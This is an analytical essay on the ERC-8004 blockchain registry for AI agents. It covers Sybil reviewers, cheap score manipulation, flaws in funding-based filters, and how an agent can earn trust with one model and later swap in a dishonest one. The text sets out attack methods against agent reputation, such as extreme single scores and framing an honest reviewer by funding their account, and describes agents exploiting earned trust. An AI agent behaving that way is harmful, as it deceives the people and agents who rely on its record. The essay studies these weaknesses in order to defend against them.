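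ERC-8004, the registry standard for AI agents, is a real-world test of reputation when identities are easy to create. It has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. Agents register an identity, and anyone with a blockchain account can post scores about them. An agent's owner and authorised operators are barred from rating it, but they can open another account and rate it from there.

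Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all of the roughly 155,000 reports posted up to 13 May 2026 on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The median fee for posting a report was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. At the Base price, outvoting 1,000 honest reviewers would cost about $2.70, plus the small cost of funding the accounts.

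An attacker may need far fewer reports than that, because the registry averages scores and enforces no scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 reports with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting scores to 100 would stop this, but an attacker could still post several perfect scores. If an agent has $n$ reports with an average of $m$, raising the average to $\tau$ takes

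$$n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau}$$

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with ten reports averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90, at a cost of about 3 cents on Base. Among agents with ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent needed only one more perfect score to reach 90.

A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and another account usually has to send it. Xiong and colleagues used these first payments to find Sybil identities. They traced the payments back from each reviewer and flagged those who shared a source, including across blockchains. They did not count smart contracts (programs that can hold and send money) as a shared source. They then recalculated agents' scores without the flagged reviewers' reports.

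| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of reports from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged report | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid report after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

### When discounting leaves nothing

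On Base, removing the flagged reports left 24,822 agents without any valid report, so a reader can't use the registry to tell any good agents among them from any fraudulent ones. Discounting false praise is useful when honest reports remain, and most rated agents on BSC and Base had none.

Where other reports remained, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum, so the flagged reports had probably inflated it. On BSC, removal raised the median by 9.1 points, but this is weak evidence of smears. One group of 20 BSC reviewers wrote 21,863 reports, about three-quarters of that blockchain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. Reviewers who routinely give a 70 can lower a good average without intending to hurt the agent. The registry also mixes ratings out of 100 with yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so a shift of a few points is hard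 to interpret.

Instead of removing flagged reviewers, a community can count each linked group as one reporter. This treats shared funding as evidence of copying, which can be innocent, and would save some information if the group were honest. But if an agent's owner controls the group, the one remaining report is still self-promotion.

### Who else shares a funder

Sharing a source of money does not prove that two reviewers are the same party. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from a single account, so two strangers could have the same first funder. The same could happen to users of a platform that pays their first fees. Xiong and colleagues do not discuss exchange accounts and give no error rate. Their percentages therefore measure how many reviewers share a source of funds, and the number of liars could be much lower.

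An attacker could also exploit the rule. If it knew the address of an honest reviewer's new, empty account, it could send that account a tiny payment before anyone else did. The reviewer would then appear to belong to the attacker's group, and a filter would remove the reviewer's criticism.

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence than their funding. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 accounts to one operator. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. Eighty independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way. But these accounts wrote only 800 of the 122,798 reports on Base, too few to confirm that the other flagged reviewers were fake. The flagging rule on its own would also have missed these accounts, because it ignores first payments that arrive through a smart contract, as theirs did.

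The BSC group matters more because it wrote most of that blockchain's reports, including 6,295 in one day. These reports were surely automated, but that doesn't make them false. A monitoring service that tests hundreds of agents and posts its results from 20 accounts could produce a similar record, though all its reports would still come from one source.

### Dealings that leave no record

Xiong and colleagues also looked for evidence that reviewers had dealt with the agents they rated. At least 98.7% of reports on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment the researchers looked for.

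One objection is that agents do most of their work off the blockchain. A customer might pay by card, or test a free service, and then post an honest review with no record of the transaction there. The same objection came up in replies to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David's analysis on an Ethereum research forum. The analysis used Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 and found that agents rarely rated one another and that 95% had no reviewers. One reply asked whether trust between agents was missing or just invisible. OB-David agreed that the limits of the data were significant, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage posting.

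This is a good reason not to treat every undocumented report as fake. But it doesn't make the registry more useful, because readers can't see the private dealings either and so can't tell an honest review without evidence from an invented one. Private dealings also don't explain why 80 accounts would behave identically and then stop posting.

Proof of payment does not help identify honest reports if nobody checks it, because reviewers can write anything in that field. Of the 770 reports on Base that claimed to include such proof, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reports without evidence.

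### What the standard leaves to its users

A draft of Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard warned that summaries of an agent's scores are open to Sybil attacks unless readers filter them by reviewer. It said other developers were expected to build systems that rate the reviewers. The contracts now in use require anyone who requests a summary to list the reviewers to include. This avoids the symmetric scoring that Cheng and Friedman proved vulnerable, but readers still have to know which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

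The draft also required reviewers to have the rated agent's authorisation. This would have blocked smears from strangers, but a dishonest agent could have authorised its own fake customers and refused anyone it planned to cheat. The contracts now in use have no such rule.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the next version, by default, separate working agents from empty registrations, define a scale for each kind of score, replace the average with a median or trimmed mean, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. These changes would stop a single extreme score from deciding an agent's reputation. But a median protects an agent only while most reports are honest, and one liar can easily create enough fake identities to outnumber the honest reviewers.

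Xiong and colleagues' proposal to tie each report to a verified payment or task would help more. A liar could still buy from its own agent and get most of the money back, but it would lose any fee on the sale. With a 5% fee, a fake purchase of 70 cents would cost 3.5 cents, about 13 times the current cost of a report on Base. They also propose making influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their report. The deposit only works if whoever judges the dispute is reliable.

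Finally, they recommend grouping reviewers by source of funds or certified identity and limiting each group's influence. They would also bar accounts in an owner's funding group from rating that owner's agent. This should catch careless attackers, who now have little reason to hide. A careful one could fund each account through a separate withdrawal from a large exchange. If the filter grouped all the exchange's customers together, many honest reviewers would have almost no influence, but if it exempted exchanges, the attacker could evade it. Certified identities would avoid this problem, but they bring back the central authority that an open registry is meant to avoid. Xiong and colleagues leave testing against adaptive attackers to future work.

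### One name, many agents

Even a perfect filter for fake identities would miss the opposite problem, where one name covers a succession of different agents. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation requires someone who persists, whose past conduct predicts their future conduct, and who suffers when others stop trusting them. An AI agent is a combination of a model, a prompt, a memory and a set of tools, and its owner can replace any of these without changing its name, which leaves earlier reports describing an agent that no longer exists.

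Hu and colleagues describe how an owner can build a good record with a careful model and then switch to a dishonest one, or discard a name with a bad record and restart the same agent under a new one. They also describe how someone else can copy a trusted agent's behaviour, change the copy and profit from its resemblance to the original. ERC-8004 allows the switch to a dishonest model because its scores belong to a registered identity, whatever software runs behind it. The identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

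Hu and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that reputation is structurally unsuited to language-model agents. A restaurant can replace its chef and keep its name, but its reviews still matter because the owner loses customers if the food gets worse. Similarly, if an agent's owner chooses its model and receives its earnings, a bad reputation punishes the owner, who can fix the problem. The agent does not have to feel punished. In ALIGN's donation game, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner donated only when its prompt gave future payoffs enough weight.

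The argument is much stronger when the owner can easily abandon the name, or when nobody knows that the agent has changed. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but point out that deposits would not make an agent's behaviour more consistent. Readers can partly allow for hidden changes by trusting old reports less. Suppose an agent has a Beta score of 0.8, but there is a 20% chance that its owner has since replaced the model with one the reader knows nothing about. The reader should then expect good behaviour with probability

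$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$$

This works for routine upgrades, but it badly underestimates the danger from an owner who waits for the most valuable deal before making the switch, because a change is then most likely when the reader has the most to lose. This is partly why Hu and colleagues would rather restrict and monitor what agents can do than rely on punishing them afterwards.
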